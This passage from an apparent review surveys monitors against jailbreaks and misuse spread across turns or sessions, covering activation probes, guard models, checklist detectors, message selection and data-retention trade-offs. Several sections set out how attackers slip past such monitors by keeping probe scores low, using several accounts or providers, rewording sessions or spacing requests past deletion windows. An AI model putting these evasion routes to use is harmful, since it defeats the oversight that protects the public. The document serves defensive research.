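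The guarantee does not limit how many harmless conversations the monitor ends, so a monitor that blocked every conversation would satisfy it. That number depends on how well the score separates harmless conversations from attacks. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem reduced false refusals by combining existing jailbreak classifiers with a measure of how unusual a turn is compared with a collection of harmless ones.

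The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, so it gives less protection against repeated attempts. With ten independent tries against a 90 per cent guarantee, an attacker could have a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

Its main assumption is that the new attack comes from the same source as the attacks used to set the level, as if someone had shuffled them all together and drawn the new one at random. The attacker can adapt within a conversation, as long as the attackers in the original set did so too. The researchers suggest that a developer could meet this assumption by hiring randomly chosen teams to attack the model. But real attackers are not a random sample of hired testers, and one who has learned how the monitor behaves may act unlike anyone in the original set.

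A defender can at least watch for such a change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes applying change detection, the family of methods that includes the running sum, to the monitor's own scores. If the pattern of scores shifts, the old guarantee may no longer hold, and the defender may have to rebuild it under the new conditions. With Conf-Guard, that means finding and labelling examples of the new attacks.

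## Can signals inside the model raise the alarm in time?

TurnGate and DeepContext each run a second network that reads the text of a conversation, whereas a probe reads the activations of the protected model. Zhao and colleagues found that these activations can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model does not refuse it, so a probe might catch requests whose wording shows little sign of harm. A probe also takes so little compute that it can run on every token and raise an alarm while the model is still reading a request or writing an answer.

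### What a second model costs

A language model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use Google's open Gemma 3 models as an example in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A guard model with 4 billion parameters performs about 8 billion operations per token. If it protects a model with 27 billion parameters and both process every token once, it adds about 15 per cent to the arithmetic.

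A guard that rereads the conversation at every turn needs more computation. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the guard will have processed 210,000 tokens after 20 turns, although the conversation contains only 20,000. Storing intermediate results avoids much of this repetition. Delay is harder to avoid, because to stop a harmful answer, a service has to hold back text until the guard has read it. When an agent performs a long task, this delay can occur at every step.

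A probe avoids most of these costs because the protected model has already computed the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activations h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

z = w · h + b

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In the Gemma example, h joins 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers. Computing z takes about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the guard model uses.

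Another way to reuse computation is to ask the model about its own conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief safety assessment. The computation from reading the conversation is still in memory, so the model processes only the instruction and a few new words. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. Anthropic says the method revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified. But the assessment comes after the reply, too late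 to block the answer that completes a harmful goal.

### A probe first, then a guard model

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were guard models trained on synthetic examples that followed written rules. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent but raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Their main weakness was that separate classifiers judged the user's input and the model's output, so they could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together.

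The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 works in three steps.

1. A linear probe reads the activations from all layers and scores every exchange as the model generates its answer.
2. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5. This does not yet block anything.
3. The guard judges the answer in the context of the conversation, and the system combines the two scores: z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(guard). It blocks the answer if the result is too high.

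If the probe gives a score of 2 and the guard gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the guard can cancel a false alarm. The probe can therefore flag far more traffic than it would be practical to refuse. But the guard can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses, because exchanges the probe passes never reach the guard. An attacker only has to keep the probe's score low to get past this system.

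Most of the savings come from replacing the small guard model in the first stage with a probe. In an earlier version, that model cost about a third as much as the larger second-stage guard and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the larger guard costs 1 unit per exchange, the earlier version costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, more than three-quarters of it for the first stage. The probe costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic, so the total is roughly 0.055 units, an eighth as much. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

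Training the probe posed a problem of timing. The training labels applied to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an answer as it appears. A harmful exchange can begin with exactly the same words as a harmless one, and a probe that gave every token equal weight would learn to be suspicious of that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position in the training loss by

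wₜ ∝ exp(z̄ₜ / τ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ was set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, even if harm follows later, but a confident alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty. The averaging keeps a single odd token from blocking an answer.

The table compares the final system with the three that came before it.

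| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

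The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live service, in which the researchers scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate includes refusals of harmful queries, so the system made at most 500 false refusals per million queries. Anthropic compares it with 0.38 per cent for the original classifiers. But the table's version of the older design already refused only 0.073 per cent, so the probe cannot account for most of that improvement. The two intermediate systems refused slightly fewer queries than the final one.

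In the security test, testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A flaw counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one high-risk flaw in the final system and none that worked on all eight questions.

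One flaw is too few for a precise comparison. If the final system had been as weak as the one in the first row, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The result also depends on who was attacking. Experts outside the bounty programme got all eight answers from the third system in the table, using considerable effort and automated tools. Automation has improved since then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Hours of human effort are therefore becoming a poorer guide to what a well-equipped attacker could find.

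### A score for every token

Cybersecurity is harder to monitor because defenders and intruders do much of the same work. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) developed the Iris Cyber Probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe is tiny by comparison, with about 350,000 trainable parameters.

Like DeepContext, Iris keeps a running state, but it updates that state at every token from Beam's activations instead of once per message from the text. Each score can therefore depend on earlier messages as well as the current token, and the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the conversation.

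The training labels are just as detailed. A language model first divided each conversation into parts containing one request, action or explanation. Suppose a user asks an agent to steal a password, the agent refuses, and the user then asks for help with a spreadsheet. The first part is harmful and the other two are harmless, but a single label for the whole conversation would mark all three as harmful. A judge model then answered a fixed set of questions about each part. If its uncertain answers led to different verdicts, the part stayed unlabelled. The training set had just over a million labelled parts from about 52,000 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens.

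When Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe with one label per conversation, it was better at detecting that a conversation contained harm but worse at locating it. That version might suit a defender who wants to review suspicious accounts, but one who wants to stop a harmful step without interrupting a refusal needs a probe trained on more detailed labels.

The next table compares Iris with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text monitor. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations.

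| Test | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful parts of agent conversations caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests about cybersecurity flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

Iris flagged 5.44 per cent of the harmless agent conversations, slightly over the target. Its large advantage on the agent conversations is partly due to the test's design. Iris had trained on conversations from the same sources, with labels from the same procedure, while Kimi K3 got only a written policy and saw each part once. The test also left out the parts for which the labelling procedure had not settled on a label, and these were probably the most ambiguous.

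The advantage disappeared on isolated requests. Iris caught slightly more of the harmful ones than Kimi K3 but flagged twice as many harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues also measured AUROC restricted to false-positive rates below 10 per cent. Iris scored 0.867, and the three text monitors scored between 0.877 and 0.893. Iris's training had focused on long agent conversations, and a single request gives it little history to use.

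Iris raised few false alarms in the coding sessions, which is reassuring because some sessions were more than a million tokens long and it could have raised one at any token. The text monitors raised even fewer, but they judged each session as a whole, so they had far fewer chances to raise one.

The researchers tested Iris by replaying attacks that an automated system from the security company Gray Swan had run against Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent when they counted an attack as blocked if Iris flagged it by the end of the model's response. Most flags came before the answer began, early enough to prevent any harmful output.

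The result looks less complete when counted by prohibited behaviour. Of the 88 behaviours the attacks covered, 77 had at least one successful attack before monitoring, and 16 still had at least one that went unflagged with monitoring. This count matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The attacking system had also received no feedback from Iris, so it could not learn to avoid messages that set off the probe.

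The probe adds negligible arithmetic, but holding text back until it has been scored still takes time or hardware. Alfano and colleagues measured this effect on a working server instead of relying on operation counts. Users received each piece of text only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and four graphics processors, running the probe on one of those processors cut total output by 4.8 per cent and raised the median wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding another processor just for the probe reduced the loss to 0.6 per cent, but output per processor fell by about a fifth.

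### The path through a conversation

A gradual attack has to lead the model from harmless talk to a harmful request. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) tests whether the model's activations move further in such conversations than in ordinary ones. At each user turn t, the method takes the activation vₜ at the last token of the conversation so far. The distance from the previous turn's activation, ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖, is the length of one step, and the path length is the sum of the steps.

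Suppose each activation had only two entries, and the activations over three turns were (1, 0), (4, 4) and (4, 16). The steps between them are 5 and 12 units long. At the third turn, the latest step is 12, the total path length is 17, the average step is 8.5 and the step length has grown by 7. The fifth measure is the cosine similarity between the last two points, about 0.86. A classifier receives these five numbers together with the current activation, and flags the conversation if it estimates the probability of an attack at above 0.5 at any turn.

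On conversations written by a language model, adding the five numbers raised detection from 76.2 to 93.8 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 3.5 per cent. Similar classifiers worked on four open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, but each model needed its own.

Some of this signal may simply be conversation length. A path can only get longer as turns accumulate. Kulkarni dropped the turn number from the inputs for this reason, but the remaining measures still determine it, because

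t = 1 + (length of path) / (average step).

In the example, 17 / 8.5 = 2 steps, so this is turn 3. The classifier could therefore still learn that attacks in the training data tend to be a certain length.

The training labels mattered even more than the measures. In Kulkarni's synthetic data, each turn is labelled benign, pivoting (steering towards harm) or adversarial. When Kulkarni trained on one label per conversation instead, the false-positive rate rose from 0.5–2 per cent to 50–59 per cent. A likely reason is that the harmless opening turns of every attack were then labelled as attacks, and a single suspicious turn is enough to flag a conversation.

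Fine-grained labels did not help when the training conversations were unrepresentative. After training on synthetic data alone, the classifier flagged 99.1 per cent of harmless chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between real people and chatbots. Kulkarni then added real chats and a third source to the training data. The best version caught 89.4 per cent of attacks in a mixed test set and flagged 2.4 per cent of harmless conversations. On the real chats alone, the detection rate was between 47 and 71 per cent.

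Even those lower figures don't show how well the method finds disguised harm, because the labels for the real chats came from an automated moderation filter that judged one message at a time. An attack that got past the filter would have been labelled harmless, and flagging it would have counted as a false positive.

The method is more likely to flag an attack early when the attacker moves slowly, because it has more turns in which to detect the change of direction. In synthetic attacks with about seven pivoting turns, the classifiers flagged 66 to 83 per cent before the first openly adversarial turn, compared with 22 to 26 per cent in attacks with about two pivoting turns.

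Attackers can influence the activations through the messages they choose, so Kulkarni's claim that they can vary their wording but cannot control how the activations respond is too strong. In a simulation that shrank the movement of the activations, an attack had to suppress 80 to 90 per cent of that movement to escape detection. The study did not test attackers who knew about the probe, so nobody has shown how hard it is to write messages that do this.

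### Do these probes still react to vocabulary?

Wang and colleagues found that simple probes for harmful requests did little better than word counting on examples like those they were trained on, and flagged harmless sentences that had a similar form. Newer probes use more layers, more context and far more varied training data. This gives them a better chance of detecting a request's purpose, but the published evidence is mixed.

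One example from Alfano and colleagues is encouraging. A user first asked an agent only to check what was there, and Iris did not flag this. The user then asked the agent to destroy a company's billing records, describing the job as the routine closing of an account. Iris flagged both that request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. But the researchers chose which example to show, and it came from synthetic data similar to Iris's training data.

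Other results suggest that subject matter still affects the scores. Iris flagged 5.7 per cent of harmless cybersecurity requests but only 0.56 per cent of harmless coding sessions, even though a session has many more chances for a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The second-stage guard model can correct such errors, which is one reason to keep it.

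The probe and the guard model made different mistakes. Their rankings of attacks agreed less than those of two text classifiers did, and Cunningham and colleagues caught the most attacks by combining the probe with the guard model. The probe therefore adds information, but that information could concern topic or style, so these results don't show whether the probe recognises a request's purpose.

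Kulkarni's evidence has a similar gap. The harmless synthetic conversations covered the same subjects as the attacks, including computer security, so the classifier could not have told them apart by subject alone. Removing the 1,000 most important content features from Gemma's activations lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and Kulkarni concluded that the signal lies in the movement of the activations rather than their content. However, when the classifier used only the path measures, its false-positive rate was between 57 and 74 per cent. It needed the activations themselves, which carry the content, to avoid flagging harmless conversations.

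Several tests could distinguish between the explanations. The easiest is to repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison with word counts on the labelled parts of conversations. A comparison with language models used as monitors would be less informative, because they can also react to alarm words.

Refusals also help test whether a probe responds to words or to the model's conduct, because they often repeat the vocabulary of the request. After "I won't help you steal that password", the alarm should stop if the probe tracks conduct and continue if it tracks words. The labels Alfano and colleagues used count an alarm on such a refusal as an error, so their results on parts of conversations are better evidence on this question than a score for the whole conversation would be. However, their separate thresholds for requests and answers may have helped Iris here, so a strict test would compare refusals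 with harmful answers to the same requests.

The most important test is to apply the word removal in *The Illusion of Intent* to whole conversations instead of single requests. People would need to confirm that the removal had not changed the purpose of the conversations or the usefulness of the answers. A probe that kept its ranking in this test, unlike the probes in that study, would deserve much more trust. An attacker who can see which messages get blocked should then try to beat the probe, because ordinary rewording may miss the cues that a particular probe depends on.

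### How far developers rely on activations

Interest in activations is growing partly because text reveals less and less about what models are doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only written reasoning would therefore miss more of how the model reaches its answers, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

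Anthropic's interpretability team also works on tools that translate activations into sentences. A probe detects only what its training labels define in advance, whereas a translation could reveal something nobody thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one of which turns an activation into a description while the other tries to rebuild the activation from it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly require the description to be true, though the researchers found that descriptions became more informative as training went on.

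In December 2026, Lindsey reported that such translation tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their main purpose is to catch misbehaviour by the model itself rather than misuse by its users. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also concerns the behaviour of AI systems, and likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood. Probes for misuse already have a more central role than Lindsey would give the translation tools, since in Constitutional Classifiers++ a probe alone determines which exchanges the guard model examines.

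## Can harm spread over separate conversations be detected?

A model usually starts a new conversation without access to earlier ones, but the user still has all the answers it gave. An attacker can therefore collect the parts of a harmful result one conversation at a time, and a monitor that reads only the current conversation never receives more than one part. Isak and Dressman, who found that attacks succeeded most often when split over separate sessions, describe this as an asymmetry between a stateless agent and a stateful attacker.

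Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an OpenAI executive's example in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Security professionals often ask both questions, so only the combination hints at an attack.

To link separate conversations, a defender has to keep some information from the earlier ones. This can be a summary, such as a short note or a selection of old messages, that a monitor reads later, or a checklist of what the user has acquired. A summary can preserve details that nobody planned for, but someone has to decide what to include before the later conversations happen. A checklist avoids that decision for the items on it but omits everything else.

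### A checklist that fills up over time

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman published in August 2026, uses a checklist. Experts first write a catalogue of capabilities, meaning usable products of a conversation such as a piece of code or a finished document, and specify which ones each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the assistant's side of each session and records, for every capability in the catalogue, whether the session produced it. This gives a list v of ones and zeros. Magnet merges the lists from a user's n sessions with a logical OR:

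V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

An entry in V is 1 if at least one session produced the corresponding capability. Magnet flags the user once V contains a preset fraction of the capabilities that any one attack category requires.

Suppose a category has eight components, A to H, and the defender sets the threshold at six.

| Session | Components produced | List for the session (A–H) | Merged list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
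| 1 | A, C | 10100000 | 10100000 | 2 |
| 2 | C, D, F | 00110100 | 10110100 | 4 |
| 3 | A, F | 10000100 | 10110100 | 4 |
| 4 | B, H | 01000001 | 11110101 | 6 |

The fourth session triggers the flag, although no session produced more than three components. The third session added nothing to the total because the user already had A and F. Harmless sessions don't lower the total, so an attacker can't dilute the evidence with innocent chat, as they could if the monitor averaged suspicion scores over all of a user's sessions. The alert also lists the six components, so a reviewer knows what to check.

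### Capability and intent

Magnet's checklist leaves out why the user wanted the components. Isak and Dressman argue that a monitor infers intent from the prompt, where an attacker can state any purpose. Whatever purpose the attacker states, the product still has to work, so it is harder to disguise.

They want to keep intent as a second signal, with its own settings, alongside the evidence of what the user has obtained, so that an attacker who invents a good excuse gets past only one of the two. If a system combined both in a single score, an innocent-sounding purpose could cancel out that evidence.

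The argument is reasonable, but it overlooks that an attacker can alter a product after the conversation ends. The version the monitor checks therefore only has to be close to what the attacker needs, and the language model that fills in the checklist must identify a component that is unfinished or presented as something else.

### How Magnet compares with other detectors

Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 scenarios. All three used the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash. One detector judged each session separately. Another searched the user's whole history for the 20 messages most similar to the attack descriptions in the catalogue, then asked the model for a single verdict on them. The third was Magnet. In the table, the figure for Magnet's correct flags is derived from the other two figures in its row.

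| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Selection of 20 messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95.5% | 84.0% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, in which the detectors caught 75, 121 and 126 attacks. Looking across sessions made a large difference, but Magnet caught only about five more attacks than message selection, which could easily be chance.

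Magnet's false alarms would amount to six of the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6 per cent. In a service with a million users, 100 of them attackers, a monitor with these rates would catch 75 attackers and wrongly flag about 36,000 other users. The false-alarm rate for ordinary users could be lower, because the harmless scenarios seem to have included failed attacks as well as everyday chats.

The clearest case for a checklist comes from a test with repeated messages. Isak and Dressman copied the messages of one attack session up to 25 times to see whether this would crowd out the rest of the attack. With up to 15 copies, message selection caught between 59 and 71 per cent of 100 attacks. With 20 and 25 copies, when copies of a single message could fill all 20 places in the selection, it caught 44 and 43 per cent.

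Magnet's detection rate stayed between 62 and 73 per cent. Copies can't change the result of a logical OR, so this variation probably comes from the language model giving different results for similar sessions. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors, although according to the paper's introduction it weakened message selection.

### Choosing what to remember

Isak and Dressman based their message-selection detector on a design from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, April 2026). This benchmark contains 26 attacks of different types, 14 ordinary harmless cases and 14 harmless cases that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request. Each case involves an agent with a written policy, such as a customer-support assistant that must not share passwords. On average, an attack has about four harmful fragments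 scattered over 24 sessions. Many of the attacks target the organisation that runs the agent, whereas Magnet is designed to find users who extract something harmful from a model.

The benchmark has two versions. In the second, a language model reworded suspicious sessions to get them past a judge that reads one session at a time, but kept concrete details such as file names. Azarafrooz gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three views of each case.

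| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Attack-like harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of up to 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The first column shows that a single session can be enough to detect an attack spread over many. The reworded version is the better test, because the single-session judge no longer flags any session in 12 of its attacks. Five of these 12 were detected from the full log, and six from the selection of messages.

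When given the full log, the model missed six reworded attacks that the single-session judge still caught, apparently because the few suspicious sessions were hard to spot among many that looked routine. Even the longest log took up less than 15 per cent of the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so the logs were not too long for it to read.

The selection works by looking for messages that are unusual for the agent in question. A language model writes examples of messages that comply with the agent's policy, and a second program turns each one into an embedding, x. The average of these embeddings is μ, and the matrix Σ describes how they vary. A new message gets a score and a weight:

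s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

weight = max(0, s(x) − τ)

The threshold τ is set so that most compliant examples get no weight. Suppose each message is represented by a single number, the compliant examples average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and τ is 2. A message at 12 is one standard deviation from the average and scores 0.5, so the program discards it. A message at 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 4.5, so the program selects it with a weight of 2.5. When there are more than 50 entries, the program merges close neighbours, favouring pairs with high combined weight, and keeps the text of the heavier entry.

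This merging step should protect against the flood of copies that defeated Isak and Dressman's version, because identical messages are at distance zero and the program would merge them first. The weakness they found may therefore come from how they selected messages rather than from carrying messages forward in general.

The selection had some advantages in this comparison. The rewording targeted the single-session judge and was not adapted to the selection. An attacker who knew how the selection worked would try to write messages close to the compliant average. This seems to have happened by accident in one case, where the rewording made the messages less unusual, so they dropped out of the selection and the model missed an attack that it caught with the full log. The model also received different instructions with the selection, which may account for some of the gain.

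There were only 26 attacks, so the margins of error are wide. The 95 per cent interval runs from 54 to 86 per cent for 19 catches and from 32 to 68 per cent for 13. Azarafrooz, of the company Intrinsec AI, asks readers to treat every number as a rough direction because the samples are so small. The data are also synthetic. Anthropic made both the model that judged the cases and the one that reworded them, so the results may not hold for other companies' models.

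The results support one part of Isak and Dressman's argument. Rewording the attacks changed the sessions' apparent purpose but kept the details, and the two simplest methods of reading users' messages lost nearly half their detections. A detector that reads outputs might have lost fewer, but neither study tested Magnet on the reworded attacks.

### Safety summaries in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses a form of summary in ChatGPT. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that suggested a serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long to take it into account.

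The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI tested them in simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. In the same update, OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of what a user had said earlier in a long conversation.

| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Across separate conversations | 39% | 52% |
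| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |

OpenAI does not give the rates of safe responses before the update, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If the model had previously responded safely half the time, a relative gain of 39 per cent would bring it to about 70 per cent, while a gain of 39 percentage points would bring it to 89 per cent. The tests were internal and used deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often the notes help in real conversations.

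In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a note can affect several later conversations, and a user who doesn't know about the note can't correct it. Deleting notes after a limited time reduces this risk. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

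OpenAI said only that it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. The existing results may not carry over, because a person in distress often shows signs of it unintentionally, while an attacker who minimises refusal triggers removes such signs on purpose. A later extension also concerned violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that when a user's recent chats contained warning signs, ChatGPT would be more careful with information that could be misused.

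### Several accounts, providers and models

Any record of this kind has to be linked to a user. Magnet attaches its checklist to a user ID, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses only one. In the example with eight components, an attacker with two accounts could obtain four components through each, and neither account would reach the threshold of six. Lowering the threshold to four would catch this attacker but also flag more harmless users.

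The defender could instead link accounts that share a payment card, a device or an internet address, as Isak and Dressman suggest. But colleagues in one office may share an internet address, and families share devices. The merged records of several innocent people fill a checklist faster than any one person's record would. If the attacker uses a stolen account, the attacker's components go onto a legitimate customer's record.

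An attacker can get around even perfect linking of conversations within one company by using several companies' models. Isak and Dressman expect that an attacker would do better by sending each part to whichever company's model is least likely to recognise it, though they did not test this. Competing companies would have to share records about their users to detect such an attack. OpenAI has reported attackers who appeared to use several companies' models.

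An attacker can run an openly available model on their own computer, which leaves no record with any provider. If an open model supplies three of the eight components, a commercial service will see at most five. However, the service could not have withheld those three anyway, since anyone can get them from the open model. Monitoring is most useful for the components that only the strongest models can provide, and a defender could give those more weight. Magnet counts all components equally, and Isak and Dressman leave weighting to future work.

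### Harms missing from the catalogue

A checklist detects only attacks that an expert has already broken into components. Isak and Dressman compare it to virus scanners that look for known signatures, which work well on familiar threats but can't recognise new ones. Both kinds of attack in their test were in the catalogue, so the 75 per cent result doesn't measure performance on attacks outside it.

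Even a familiar goal may be split into parts in more than one way. In the secret-number game, a defender might list the number's twenty binary digits and flag any player who has learned most of them. A player who asks about remainders instead (does the number leave 2 when divided by 7?) could work out the number without asking for a digit. Pramod and colleagues make a similar point about all monitors, arguing that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance, so benchmark results probably overstate a system's safety against inventive attackers.

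Message selection depends less on such a list. Azarafrooz's version needs only the agent's policy and examples of normal requests, so it could detect a new attack if some of the attack's messages looked out of place. That works for a customer-support agent with a narrow job, but a general assistant receives requests about almost anything, so it is much harder to say what would be unusual.

### Users who need the same components

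Someone who teaches office staff to recognise fraudulent emails needs realistic examples, and a professional security tester needs many of the same tools as an intruder. Both would fill the same checklist as an attacker, so a detector that deliberately ignores purpose cannot distinguish them from attackers. At least some of the harmless cases in Isak and Dressman's test came from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which probably includes few such people. Azarafrooz's attack-like harmless cases are closer to this problem, and even the best of the three methods flagged 3 out of 14 of them.

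False alarms also accumulate over time. Suppose each session by a harmless user has a 1 per cent chance of adding any given component, because of a real need or a mistake by the language model, and that these chances are independent. The user has about a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching six of the eight components after 30 sessions, and a 39 per cent chance after 100. A list whose entries never expire would eventually flag many of a service's most frequent users.

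Deleting old entries is the obvious remedy, but it also helps patient attackers. If the defender deletes entries after 30 days and an attacker collects six components evenly over 60 days, the list will hold only about three of them at a time.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

Many companies use AI models under an arrangement called zero data retention, in which the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often need this to meet their duties of confidentiality. But it removes the history that a monitor would need to link separate conversations.

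Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company now keeps these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its examples include espionage campaigns and attackers who try hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for instance after an automated flag, and Anthropic records every access in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

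The company expected customers to dislike the rule. It wrote in a risk report quoted by Axios that the decision could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI took a different approach in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the alert and share more information to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

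Anthropic then announced a similar option. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyber or biological misuse and stolen credentials, and the records can stay in the customer's cloud account. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. This makes sense when the culprit is an employee or a thief with a stolen password, but it offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, who would then receive the alert.

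Both schemes still require someone to keep a record. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's review of OpenAI's terms, reports that the system keeps encrypted prompts and responses in the customer's storage for 30 days when a safety classifier flags an interaction or a sampling rule selects it. This record could miss parts of a decomposition attack, because parts that look harmless would rarely trigger the classifier and would be kept mainly when the sampling rule picked them. If the rule picked half of all interactions at random, the chance that it kept all six parts of an attack would be less than 2 per cent.

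Separate storage also makes it harder to link accounts. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, but its announcement does not explain how it would combine records that different customers hold under different keys. The scheme also does not cover people on ChatGPT's consumer plans, whose data settings are unchanged.

A checklist could reduce the loss of privacy, because the defender could delete the conversations and keep only the checklist's ones and zeros. But a reviewer then could not check whether an entry was a mistake, and a professional could not point to the original conversation to show what the work was for. The defender also could not search old conversations for a component that experts added to the catalogue later.

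## What should a system do when the purpose is unclear?

When a monitor flags a conversation, the system's response should depend on how likely the flag is to be correct. That likelihood depends on how common misuse is as well as how good the monitor is.

### How much a flag proves

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90 of the 100. If the monitor's false-positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or about 0.9 per cent, are correct. If the false-positive rate is 0.05 per cent, it flags about 500 harmless conversations, and about 15 per cent of its flags are correct.

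In general, if a share π of conversations is harmful, and the monitor has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

share of flags that are correct = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

For half the flags in this example to be correct, the false-positive rate f would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless conversations. Attackers who hide their purpose make flags both rarer and less reliable. If the monitor caught only 10 of the 100 harmful conversations with f at 0.05 per cent, the share of correct flags would drop from 15 to 2 per cent, because harmless users would set off as many false alarms as before.

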